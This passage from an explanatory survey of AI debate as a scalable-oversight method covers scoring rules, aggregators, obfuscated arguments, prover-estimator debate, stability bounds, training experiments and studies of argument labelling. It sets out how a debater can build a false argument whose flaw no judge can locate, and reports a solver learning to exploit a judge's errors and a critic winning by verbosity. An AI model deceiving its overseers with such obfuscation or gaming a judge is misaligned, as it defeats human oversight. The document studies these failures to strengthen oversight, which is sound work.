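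Demski chose these unequal numbers so that debaters would not gain by lying. Suppose a false reply convinces the judge and earns one point. The debate then ends immediately with probability *p*; otherwise, the opponent exposes the lie. If the liar loses one point when exposed, the average gain is 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p*, so lying is always worthwhile. If the liar loses two points, the average is 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is a loss whenever *p* is below one half.

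Rohin Shah replied that debate could rest on a weaker form of *factored cognition*, the idea that people can answer hard questions by breaking them into easier ones. In the strong form, a person can find the breakdown. Shah requires only that a suitable tree of subquestions exists for every question with a correct answer, and leaves the debaters to find it. A person must be able to check each leaf, and to check each higher answer assuming the answers below it are correct. An honest first player presents the subclaims, and the opponent must dispute one or concede. Each dispute moves one step down the tree, so the honest player eventually wins at a leaf.

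Demski objected that the opponent might refuse to go down the tree of subclaims. Suppose one player argues that 2 + 2 = 4 because 2 − 1 = 1, 2 + 1 = 3 and 1 + 3 = 4. The other answers that 2 + 3 = 6, so 2 + 2 must be 5. The second player cannot say which of the first player's steps is wrong, and instead challenges the first to find a mistake in the rival argument, whose tree might never end. Shah preferred the rules of Barnes and colleagues, under which debaters must address each other's arguments. Demski pointed out that these rules still let the dishonest debater choose which branch to explore. Shah agreed, and suggested exploring both debaters' arguments in parallel, which would take twice the work.

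Shah also claimed that Demski's assumption implied his own. If every bad argument has a defeater and the debaters can find it, one can build a tree of questions such as "what is the best defeater of this answer?" Demski replied that the judge cannot check the answer "there is none" and has to trust it. He added that no argument could support some correct answers. For example, Plato may have eaten fish two days before he met Socrates, but nobody can establish this now.

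Demski conceded that his scoring rule helped, at best, under odd assumptions that would make debate look hopeless anyway. If a dishonest player can always find another convincing reply, the judge cannot tell honest play from dishonest play. Shah conceded that Demski's assumptions did not imply that a checkable tree exists. He had been treating an answer as honest if arguments for it eventually had no defeaters left, and he agreed that this was different from being true.

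Shah and Demski still disagreed about whether good arguments also have defeaters. Shah thought that at least some must have none, because if every argument had a defeater, no scoring rule could favour honesty in the worst case. In Dung's terms, the grounded extension would then be empty, so a cautious judge would accept nothing. Demski preferred to assume that convincing replies to good arguments exist but are harder to find during training. He added that spelling this out had made him somewhat less confident in debate.

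Demski's version needs only attacks, while Shah's needs support from sets of subclaims. For large claims, Shah's assumption is hard to avoid. Barnes objected in the same discussion that a judge who cannot trust the claims lower in a huge tree would need an enormous number of debates to reach a good answer. Demski replied that he had meant his argument for problems with short explanations, such as finding a good route for a travelling salesman, where the judge can check the whole route once somebody points out the mistakes.

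### Agreeing on the aggregator in advance

More recent protocols specify before the debate begins how subclaims combine. An *aggregator* is the rule that computes a claim's truth value from those of its subclaims. Li and colleagues formally define it as taking a claim, a fixed number of subclaims and a truth value for each. It first accepts or rejects the decomposition. If it accepts, it must return the correct truth value for the claim whenever the subclaims' values are correct.

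All parties agree on the aggregator at the start, but the debaters produce the tree of claims as they go. Li and colleagues assume that a person can easily verify that the aggregator meets the definition. The aggregator may reject valid decompositions that are hard to verify, and a debater who proposes a rejected decomposition loses immediately. A debater also loses immediately for giving inconsistent answers, such as saying that C is true but that S2, which C needs, is false.

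The simplest aggregator is AND. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, apply it to the record of a computation that checks a proof. The claim that all the steps are correct is true exactly when both halves of the record are correct. Each half can be split the same way until only single steps remain, so a record of eight steps needs three levels. Li and colleagues also use majority vote. In their example, a statistical assumption counts as justified if most published papers in the field are correct and support it, with one subclaim for each paper.

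An aggregator resembles the acceptance condition of an abstract dialectical framework, which also computes a claim's value from the values of those below it. But an acceptance condition defines when to accept a claim, whereas an aggregator's output has to match the claim's truth value, which is independent of the aggregator. This requirement is stricter than requiring the subclaims to be sufficient for the claim. "The load test was sound" may be a good reason to accept S2, but S2 can still be true without it if the model is sound. A decomposition of S2 into the test alone would therefore fail, and the aggregator would need to combine the test and the model with OR.

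The protocols also differ in who splits a claim and who picks the subclaim to pursue.

| Protocol | Who splits the claim | Who picks the subclaim | How the subclaims combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime counting, Irving and colleagues | Alice | Bob | The counts add up, and both must be correct |
| December 2020 rules, Barnes and Christiano | Both debaters, each for their own answer | A debater who pays | The debaters can dispute it |
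| Prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues | The prover | The prover, after the estimator gives probabilities | Fixed in advance |
| 2026 protocol, Li and colleagues | Alice | Bob, by a weighted random draw | Fixed in advance |

If the aggregator is fixed, the debate no longer includes the question added in 2020, so the critic cannot attack the inference. Suppose all three subclaims about the bridge are true but the approach road is flooded. AND would then return "true" for a false claim, so a correct aggregator has to reject the decomposition. If it accepts the decomposition, a critic who knows about the flood has no false subclaim to pick and will lose. To prevent this, somebody has to notice before the debate starts that the engineer should have listed "the approach road is open" as a fourth subclaim.

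## Why are claims that need every subclaim hard to check?

A debate that follows one branch depends on a critic who can identify a false subclaim. But in a long argument, a critic can be sure that some step is false without knowing which one. Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem in their debates between people. They call an argument *obfuscated* if it is false but has so many plausible steps that neither debater can locate the flaw.

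### Hiding a flaw by splitting

Barnes and Christiano use formal logic to show how a debater can build such an argument without knowing where the flaw will end up. (In formal logic, "if P, then F" is false only when P is true and F is false.) Suppose Alice has to defend a false claim, F. She picks a statement P that has a 50% chance of being true and argues in two steps:

- Step 1: P
- Step 2: if P, then F

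Since F is false, exactly one step is false: step 2 if P is true, and step 1 if it isn't. Alice now picks two more statements with even odds, Q and R, and splits each step in two:

- 1.1: if Q, then P
- 1.2: if 1.1 is true, then P
- 2.1: if R, then step 2 is true
- 2.2: if 2.1 is true, then step 2 is true

The first two statements imply P, and the last two imply step 2, so all four together imply F. Exactly one of them is false:

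| P | Q or R | The false statement |
|---|---|---|
| false | Q is true | 1.1 |
| false | Q is false | 1.2 |
| true | R is true | 2.1 |
| true | R is false | 2.2 |

If P, Q and R are independent, each row has a probability of 1/4. Alice can split every statement again in the same way. A true statement always splits into two true ones, and a false statement into one true and one false, so the tree always has exactly one false leaf. After *k* rounds there are 2^*k* leaves, and checking one leaf at random finds the false one with probability 1/2^*k*. That is 1 in 4 after two rounds, 1 in 1,024 after ten, and less than 1 in a million after twenty.

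The critic may know from a sound argument that F is false, but this doesn't show which of its joint premises is false. To find the false premise, the critic would have to know whether P is true, then whether Q or R is, and so on down the tree. Alice can choose statements that neither debater can settle.

Alice picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if her answer is right and about as likely as not to be true if her answer is wrong. She then argues that the subclaim is true and that it supports her answer. After repeating this many times, she is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything. Barnes and Christiano believe they could construct such arguments for every physics question in their study.

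### Honest arguments look the same

Honest arguments can also be long and need every step, so a judge who distrusts all arguments of this kind would reject honest ones too. One of the honest trees that Barnes and Christiano drew had about 30 nodes with less than half of it expanded. Whether the argument is honest or obfuscated, one debater says that the chance of a flaw is low enough to trust it, and the other says that the chance is too high. Every step the judge checks is correct in an honest argument, and almost every step is correct in an obfuscated one.

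Checking a sample of the steps therefore reveals little. Suppose a judge thinks a tree of 1,024 leaves is equally likely to be sound or to contain one false leaf. The judge checks 100 leaves at random and finds nothing wrong. A sound tree always passes this check and a flawed one passes 90% of the time, so the judge's confidence that the tree is sound should rise only from 50% to about 53%.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the symmetry with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two unknown primes. The honest debater argues that the number is composite because a reliable test shows it, and supports the test's reliability with a lemma and a proof that the lemma implies this. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these two claims is false, but anyone who could reliably tell which could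 factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise reply to the honest proof that one of its steps must be wrong but it is hard to tell which.

Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge, since the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. In other cases, an expert's suspicion may rest only on a feeling that an approach will get messy, which could be hard to justify in a debate. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws. The argument has to be either small or robust enough that its conclusion is false only if many of its steps are false.

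*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the same problem in terms of computation. If exactly one of Alice's answers is wrong and neither debater knows which, Bob has to check every step, which removes the whole advantage of following one branch. The post suggests that Bob could test whether Alice can solve problems of that kind at all by giving her related problems with answers he has planted, though this works only in some cases.

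### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. Each round has three moves:

1. Alice, the *prover*, splits the current claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the *estimator*, gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, which also determines a probability for each subclaim.
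3. Alice picks the subclaim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too low, too high or about right.

Alice gains points in proportion to the error if Bob's probability is wrong in the direction she named, and loses points if it is wrong in the other direction. Before the last round, the protocol measures the error by comparing Bob's probability for a claim with the one implied by his probabilities for its subclaims. In the last round, it compares his probability with the judge's verdict.

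Bob can answer that exactly one of the four statements Alice used to defend F is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each statement a probability of 3/4 and F a probability of 0, so his answers are consistent. Suppose Alice says that 3/4 is too low, and the judge then checks one statement. She gains 1/4 of a point three times out of four and loses 3/4 of a point otherwise, which averages to zero. Saying "too high" also averages to zero, so Alice can't expect to gain from either answer if she, like Bob, doesn't know which statement is false.

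Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that takes somewhat more computation than hers and produces probabilities she cannot, on average, tell apart from the truth. The bound on Bob's computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split, so each split has to be small.

A dishonest Bob can use the same answer against a true claim. Suppose a claim needs 100 subclaims and all of them are true. Bob says that the claim is certainly false because exactly one subclaim is false, and he gives each subclaim a 99% probability of being true. Alice knows that every subclaim is true, but whichever one she points to, Bob is off by only one percentage point. He is therefore penalized very little, even though he was completely wrong about the main claim.

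The protocol therefore requires *stability*, meaning that small errors about the subclaims have a limited effect on the claim. A decomposition is *ρ-stable* if, for any way of introducing random errors that makes each subclaim's answer wrong with probability at most ε, the claim's value changes with probability at most ρε. In the example, each subclaim is wrong with probability 1/100, while the claim's value changes with certainty, so ρ must be at least 100.

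Each round's points are also worth ρ times as much as the previous round's, so an honest Alice can win back whatever she lost earlier. If the last round is worth at most one point, an honest Alice with a stable decomposition of depth *d* can expect at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) points. At depth 3, this minimum is 1/256 of a point for ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 for ρ = 10, so the training signal is much weaker for less stable arguments.

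The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly. It limited the error of each answer given the previous ones, whereas the corrected version of July 2026 limits the overall error of each answer. The difference matters for claims that need every subclaim. If exactly one of 100 subclaims is false and the first 99 turn out to be true, the last must be false. Bob's lie about it is then an error of 100% given the previous answers, so it did not qualify as a small error under the old definition. Chen, Li and Xun found the mistake and joined the paper as authors.

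If Alice has no stable argument for a true claim, she loses. So the protocol errs towards rejecting true claims, and instability doesn't help false ones. Buhl and colleagues describe the result as no answer instead of a false answer. This is safe, but not much use if it happens for a large share of the questions people care about.

Barnes made a similar objection in reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. She wrote that a judge could always have avoided obfuscated arguments by ignoring everything that might be one, and that the original problem was to tell them apart from honest arguments. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve the original examples, because stability excludes any proof that needs all its steps. Her remaining hopes are that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice and that some protocol can determine whether the debaters would recognise a flaw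 if there were one.

### Measuring how well a claim can hide a flaw

In 2026, Li and colleagues connected stability to a quantity that computer scientists already use to study how many of a function's inputs one has to read. This quantity depends on the aggregator (the agreed rule for combining subclaims) and on Alice's answers.

A *sensitive block* is a non-empty set of subclaims such that reversing Alice's answers to exactly those subclaims reverses the aggregator's output. The *fractional block sensitivity* is the largest total weight that the sensitive blocks can have when each block's weight is at least 0 and, for every subclaim, the blocks containing it have a total weight of at most 1.

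The *dual* problem instead assigns each subclaim a weight of at least 0. It minimizes the total weight, subject to the condition that the subclaims in every sensitive block have a combined weight of at least 1. By a standard theorem about linear programs, both problems have the same optimal value. Any permitted weighting of blocks therefore gives a lower bound on that value, and any permitted weighting of subclaims gives an upper bound. If the two bounds are equal, they are the optimal value.

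When a claim is the AND of *n* subclaims, all claimed true, reversing any one answer makes the output false, so each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself. Giving each of these blocks a weight of 1 is allowed and totals *n*. Giving each subclaim a weight of 1 is allowed in the dual and also totals *n*, so the fractional block sensitivity is *n*.

In a majority vote over 60 subclaims, where Alice claims 40 are true and a tie does not count as a majority, overturning the result requires reversing at least 10 of the 40. The 40 split into four separate groups of 10, each of which is a sensitive block, and giving each block a weight of 1 makes a total of 4. In the dual, each of the 40 subclaims gets a weight of 1/10. Every sensitive block contains at least 10 of them, so its weight is at least 1, and the total weight of the 40 is again 4. The result is the same for other numbers of subclaims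 if Alice claims two thirds are true, because overturning the vote always takes a quarter of those she claims are true.

A narrow majority is much more sensitive. If Alice claims that 50 of 99 subclaims are true, reversing any one of those 50 changes the result, so the value is 50.

For OR, the value depends on Alice's answers. If she claims that at least one subclaim is true, the only way to make the output false is to reverse exactly the answers she gave as true, so there is one sensitive block and the value is 1. If she claims that all *n* subclaims are false, reversing any one answer makes the output true, so the value is *n*, as it is for AND when she claims that all subclaims are true. When she claims that at least one subclaim of an AND is false, the value is 1, because the only way to make the output true is to reverse exactly the answers she gave as false.

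| Aggregator | What Alice claims | Fractional block sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AND | All *n* subclaims are true | *n* |
| AND | At least one is false | 1 |
| OR | At least one is true | 1 |
| OR | All *n* are false | *n* |
| Majority | Two thirds are true | 4 |
| Majority | 50 of 99 are true | 50 |

So AND alone does not make a claim hard to check. If Alice denies that the bridge can reopen, her denial is easy to check because she has to name a subclaim that fails. Her claim that S2, "the deck carries the load", holds because of the load test or the engineering model is also easy to check, because if S2 is false, everything she cites for it is false.

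Fractional block sensitivity is also the smallest ρ for which a decomposition is stable, if Alice's answers are correct. To see why, let the probability that exactly the answers in a given block are wrong be that block's weight times a small number ε. Each answer is then wrong with probability at most ε, and the claim's value changes with probability ε times the total weight.

### A critic who samples

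The protocol that Li and colleagues build on this measure fixes a limit ρ in advance. Alice first states her answer to the main question. Each level then works as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and gives an answer for each. If the aggregator doesn't turn these answers into the one she gave for the current claim, she loses.
2. Bob solves the dual problem. If the fractional block sensitivity is above ρ, Alice loses.
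3. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights in his solution, and the debate continues with it.

At the bottom, the judge checks the last subclaim. Alice wins if her answer to it was correct.

Bob doesn't need to know which of Alice's answers are wrong. Suppose her answer for the current claim is wrong. Correcting all her wrong answers to its subclaims would make the aggregator return the right answer, which is the opposite of hers, so those subclaims form a sensitive block. By the rule of the dual problem, this block has a weight of at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrongly answered subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does so at each of the *d* levels, the debate ends at a leaf where Alice's answer is wrong, so he catches her with probability at least ρ^-*d*.

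An honest Alice always wins if she can find a tree within the limit and answer its subclaims. These guarantees hold for each question, whatever the other debater does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over questions, and Bob's winning strategy may depend on hers.

For the tree of 1,024 leaves with two children per node and alternating AND and OR levels, if Alice claims that the root is true, the table gives a value of 2 at each of the five AND levels and 1 at each of the five OR levels. The product of these values is 32, so the catch probability is at least 1 in 32. A reasoner also had to examine 32 leaves to accept the root. In the formal-logic construction, every level is an AND, so the guarantee is only 1 in 1,024.

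Now consider a tree of width 10 and depth 3, which has 1,000 leaves. If every claim needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10 and the guarantee is 1 in 10³, or 1 in 1,000. If every claim instead rests on a majority with two thirds claimed true, ρ is 4 and the guarantee is 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64. (Ten subclaims don't divide into thirds. Eight out of twelve give exactly 4, and seven out of ten give 3.5.)

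| | AND | Majority, two thirds claimed true |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed chance of catching a false claim in one debate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 64 |
| Debates needed for a 99% chance of catching it | 4,603 | 293 |

For AND, the judge can be certain of finding the flaw by checking all 1,000 leaves once, which takes less than a quarter as many checks as 4,603 debates. A tree of width *q* and depth *d* has *q*^*d* leaves. For AND with all subclaims claimed true, ρ equals *q*, so ρ^*d* is also *q*^*d* and the protocol doesn't reduce the number of checks. Li and colleagues mention an earlier protocol in which the judge checks only one leaf, but the debaters' work still grows with the size of the whole tree.

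### Why no cleverer sampling helps

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if human judgement is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn what the judge thinks of a statement is to ask. This holds even if the checker sees the whole tree, has an honest Bob to help and can choose each question based on the previous answers.

However the checker spreads *m* questions over the leaves, there is some sensitive block it is unlikely to ask about. If the value is at least ρ at every claim in the tree, the chance of asking about any leaf in that block is at most *m*/ρ^*d*. Reversing exactly these leaves would reverse the main claim, and the checker would probably not notice. A checker who has to be right 99% of the time, whether or not the leaves are reversed, therefore needs at least 0.98 × ρ^*d* questions. For the tree of width 10 and depth 3, this means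 at least 980 questions for AND and at least 63 when ρ = 4.

The bound assumes that the leaves are all different questions and that a protocol can use nothing about human judgement except its answers. Some results on interactive proofs rely on inspecting the code of the program that does the checking, but Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could inspect human judgement this way. They leave open whether a protocol could make more use of Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

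### Training small models to play the game

These theorems assume that the debaters play well, but training may not teach them to. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Each debate started from the claim that a certain answer was correct. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and larger commercial models judged the final subclaims.

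Guan and Hou trained the estimator in every iteration to reduce its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the truth. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning every fifth iteration, rewarding it for finding subclaims that the estimator had misjudged and for splitting claims in ways that led to correct final answers.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without steady improvement, and its accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its measured distance from the original model stayed almost flat, so training had barely changed its behaviour. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, with rewards close to zero. The 8-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model,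 the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50%.

Guan and Hou describe the failure as structural and not a matter of scale. In their view, a game can reward honesty at equilibrium without giving the models a signal from which they can learn to be honest. Their evidence doesn't establish that the failure is structural, because the prover hardly changed during training, which left the incentives untested, and models that can't break a claim into relevant parts aren't yet playing the game. They list the small models, shallow trees and lack of any measure of obfuscation as limitations. The experiment shows that this training setup fails with models of up to 8 billion parameters, which are tiny by the standards of late 2026.

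A larger experiment gives some reason for optimism about training through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems and criticise solutions, with a weaker model, Flash Lite, as the judge. When they trained the solver without a critic, it learned to exploit the judge's errors, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for training on the correct answers.

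So reinforcement learning can make a debate game work, at least with more capable models. But the critic wrote a single critique of a whole solution, and nobody split claims into subclaims or estimated their probabilities, so the result doesn't show that larger models would learn prover-estimator debate or cope with obfuscated arguments. The game also needed a word limit. Without one, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every debate because the judge favoured long answers.

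### What backup arguments cost

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest making arguments more stable by adding independent evidence. For each judgement that an argument relies on, Alice supplies several pieces of evidence, and the majority decides. If a load test gives the wrong result 5% of the time, a majority of three independent tests is wrong 0.7% of the time, and a majority of nine is wrong about once in 30,000 times.

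The most obvious difficulty is the amount of evidence required. In the theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the number of pieces of evidence needed for each judgement grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. Someone also has to establish that the pieces are independent, which cannot be done by asking the judge about them one by one.

*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a short forum post, examines what happens when errors are correlated. Suppose the load tests are perfect except that they all use the same deck gauge, which is faulty 5% of the time. Each test still has an error rate of 5%, so checking the tests individually would reveal nothing unusual. But they all fail together, so the majority is also wrong 5% of the time, however many tests there are. Even a slight correlation limits how much backups can help. If the correlation between any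 two errors is 0.01, no amount of evidence makes the average more precise than 100 independent pieces would. The engineering model is a better backup for the load test than a second load test, but only if the engineers didn't adjust the model to match the gauge.

Backups also help AND less than one would expect from the error rates, because they make a false subclaim less likely but no easier to find. Suppose a claim needs *n* subclaims, each decided by a majority of three pieces of evidence, and Alice claims that every piece is sound. Reversing two pieces behind the same subclaim overturns the whole claim. Giving each such pair a weight of 1/2 yields a total of 1.5*n*. In the dual problem, a weight of 1/2 on each piece is enough and gives the same total, so the backups raise the fractional block sensitivity from *n* to 1.5*n*.

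This conflicts with the theorem, which states that the error in a claim is at most half the error in its subclaims. Under the corrected definition of stability, only an aggregator whose output never changes can meet this bound, because all the errors in a sensitive block may occur together. The theorem apparently still relies on the first definition, under which such errors did not count as small.

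Lowering the sensitivity itself requires an aggregator that tolerates some false subclaims. That is reasonable for a claim about what most studies of a drug have found, but not for the claim that the bridge is safe, because a weak deck makes the bridge unsafe however good the cables and steel are.

It is still unclear how often people can find independent evidence. Barnes thinks the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better if they had relied more on separate lines of evidence. In the same discussion, Jacob Pfau, who co-wrote the safety case sketch, proposed a test in which two debaters have seen a textbook's proof and a judge who has not seen it must decide whether the proof uses a certain theorem. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct. The honest debater would have to argue from what makes a proof natural, and Pfau is unsure what independent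 evidence for that would look like.

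## Can people and language models tell which arguments support which?

In the bridge example, we stipulated that the arrows are correct. In a real dispute, a person or a language model has to read what people said and decide which statements support or attack which others, and every semantics takes those decisions as given.

### One mislabelled support

Writers rarely state whether their reasons are linked or convergent, and mistaking one for the other can reverse the verdict on a claim. *CHECKWHY* (2024), which covers verifying causal claims, writes linked premises, which support a conclusion jointly, as P1 ∧ P2 → C, and convergent premises, which each support it separately, as P1 ∨ P2 → C.

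Suppose an annotator gets one support in the bridge graph wrong. C, "the bridge can reopen", needs S1 (the cables), S2 (the deck) and S3 (the steel), but the annotator records only S1 and S3 as joint premises and S2 as a separate reason. This changes the condition for C from S1 ∧ S2 ∧ S3 to (S1 ∧ S3) ∨ S2. When the faulty gauge defeats S2, C should fail and the bridge should stay shut, but C still holds in the annotator's graph because S1 and S3 are enough.

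The opposite mistake is to read the load test and the engineering model as joint premises for S2. S2 and C would then fall if the test were rejected, even if the model is sound.

These mistakes are hard to notice because both conditions for C have the same result as long as all three subclaims stand. The results differ in four of the eight possible combinations of values for S1, S2 and S3. People notice a wrong sign much sooner. If the annotator had recorded S3 as an attack on C, the bridge would stay shut even after a perfect repair.

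### How people label a dialogue

In *Empirical Evaluation of Abstract Argumentation*, Polberg and Hunter (2017) asked people recruited online to label the relations between statements in two invented dialogues about flu vaccines. About half of the 156 entries passed the checks on language, attention and comprehension. That left 40 responses per dialogue from 69 people, 11 of whom had completed both. Each dialogue grew over five steps, and at every step participants said whether each later statement was a reason for or against each earlier one, related to it in a way they couldn't specify, or unrelated.

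The first dialogue had six statements:

- A: hospital staff do not need flu shots
- B: staff are exposed to the virus a lot, so shots would be good for them (attacks A)
- C: a mask is enough protection (attacks B)
- D: the virus also spreads by touch, so a mask is not enough (attacks C)
- E: the vaccine itself causes flu (attacks B)
- F: the vaccine only has side effects that people mistake for flu (attacks E)

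Polberg and Hunter expected everybody to see the attacks in brackets. No more than half of the participants identified all of them at any step, and only 30% did at the last step. Seven of the 40 did so at every step. At the first step, when there was only one pair to label, 18 people called B a reason against A and 18 called it a reason for A. Polberg and Hunter attribute this split to initial confusion. Over all five steps, 60.5% of the answers for this pair were "against" and 31.5% were "for".

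Participants found it easier to see that two statements were related than to say how. Only 5% thought statement F was unrelated to statement E, but 22.5% called it a reason for E and another 20% couldn't classify it. On average, the most common label for a pair received 56% of the answers in the first dialogue and 63% in the second.

Some of the disagreement was reasonable. In the second dialogue, one speaker says that the vaccine contains only stabilisers and perhaps traces of antibiotics. The other replies that it contains thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative. Polberg and Hunter meant this as an attack, but participants called it a support in nearly 19% of their answers. Some didn't distinguish preservatives from stabilisers, so they took thimerosal as an example of the stabilisers the first speaker had mentioned.

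Experts also disagree about how arguments relate to each other. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026), three coders with expertise in EU politics labelled 481 pairs of arguments as support, attack or neither. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.30 to 0.54.

### Which predictions failed

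Polberg and Hunter had drawn only attacks, but participants saw many supports. Dung's notion of defence explains some of them. D attacks C, which attacks B, so D defends B, and participants called D a reason for B in 84% of their answers. But they also most often labelled the relation between E and C as support, although neither defends the other and both only argue for the same conclusion, A.

A bipolar approach, in which Polberg and Hunter treated defences as supports and added the implied attacks, did slightly better. For the first dialogue, super-mediated attacks accounted for two attacks in the most common participant graph that chains of attacks alone had missed. The approach found two missing supports only when Polberg and Hunter repeated the procedure. For the second dialogue, the attack-only and bipolar approaches missed the same four attacks and four supports.

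Several of those eight involve a pair of joint premises. One speaker says that the vaccine contains mercury compounds and that mercury compounds are poisonous, so the vaccine is unsafe. The first statement contradicts "the vaccine contains nothing poisonous" only when combined with the second. Participants had to label each statement separately, with no option to label the two together, and most called each one a reason against the safety claim. If somebody shows that the vaccine contains no mercury, the toxicity of mercury still counts against the vaccine in a graph with two separate attacks, unless the graph also contains an attack on the toxicity statement.

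Dung's semantics also predicts changes of mind that most participants did not make. With the intended attacks, the grounded extension excludes A at the first step, includes it at the second, and keeps alternating until it excludes A at the fifth. But 75% of participants disagreed with A at all five steps, and another 17.5% agreed with it throughout. These results don't conclusively refute the semantics, because participants relied on their own knowledge, which they did not always disclose. A graph that included their private arguments might have predicted their answers better.

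The experiment can't settle the disputes over the semantics of support either, because participants could call one statement a reason for another but couldn't label it necessary or sufficient. Polberg and Hunter knew of no study that tested whether people associate each kind of support with the implied attacks that theorists assign to it.

### Judging one step at a time

A correctly drawn graph is of little use if nobody can tell when a step in it is bad. Ought (2020), a research organisation, tested whether people can spot a bad step without seeing the rest of the argument. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then backed the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that counted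 against each step.

Each participant saw a single step and estimated how likely its conclusion was, given the subclaims or quotations below it. A claim passed only if every step in its tree passed.

The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, with an average of 4.2 steps. Participants who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With the full trees, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones.

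However, Ought chose the cut-offs for this result after seeing the data. A step failed if roughly the lowest estimate for it was below 23%, so in effect the most sceptical judge decided. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so the choice of cut-offs matters a great deal. With a less extreme cut-off, the method accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

Under the AND rule, judges who wrongly reject one sound step reject the whole tree. If they accept each sound step 90% of the time, independently of the other steps, a sound tree with four steps passes 66% of the time. One with 30 steps, about the size of one of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano drew, passes 4% of the time.

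For eight of the nine false claims that judges accepted, they had failed to notice that evidence was missing. One claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. According to the subclaims, the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. Both subclaims sound relevant, but the reviewer wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history rather than its political statement. The flaw is in the inference, as with the flooded approach road. The second expert could reply only with quotations, and so could not say that a step was missing. A trained debater who could object in plain words might have caught the flaw.

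### Language models as annotators

*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B, all much less capable than the models of late 2026. The models read the arguments of a debate as a plain list and ranked them by strength. The paper compared their rankings with those of QuAD, a formal semantics applied to the true graph. In QuAD, supporters raise an argument's initial strength and attackers lower it. The debates came without initial strengths, so the paper gave every argument the same one.

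The data were 19 short online debates and the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, which has longer debates. With simple instructions, the average rank correlation (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation) was 0.11 for both. When the prompt included three worked examples that spelled out the relations, the correlation rose to 0.46 for the online debates and 0.35 for the play.

The models also had to list the attacks and supports. Sanayei and colleagues scored these lists by F1, which combines the share of listed relations that are correct with the share of true relations that the model listed. With worked examples, the average F1 reached 0.71 on the online debates and 0.59 on the play.

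Part of this performance came from the order of the arguments. When Sanayei and colleagues shuffled the arguments in the online debates without changing the relations between them, the correlation for Llama 3 70B with three worked examples fell from 0.45 to 0.34. On the play, it fell from 0.35 to 0.17.

Wording can mislead models too. In *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (2026), a model extracted relations from debates. With prompting alone, about 18% of the attacks it found were between two arguments by the same speaker, often because of superficial similarities in wording. Also using the model's probabilities for each label reduced this share to about 7%. In *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026), Bąba and Chudziak note that models in earlier evaluations also missed implicit criticism and changed their answers when the prompt was rephrased.

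Using larger models helps to some extent. On the European Parliament debates, large reasoning models with no special training for the task did better than smaller models trained for it.

### Can a model check the graph?

In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) took graphs that human annotators had drawn for 112 short texts and inserted one defect at a time: a missing field, a duplicate identifier, a reference to a nonexistent node, or a circle of supports. Gemini 3.7 Flash then reviewed each graph three times. It caught at least 96% of the defects of each kind, including 97% of the circles, counting a defect as caught if the model found it in any of the three reviews.

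The model also wrongly reported defects in 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and for 6.2% of the correct graphs it gave different answers on identical input. False alarms were more common when a graph contained an exception, a premise that blocks an argument, because the model sometimes treated the exception as a supporting premise. An ordinary program finds all four kinds of defect in about a millisecond, with no false alarms.

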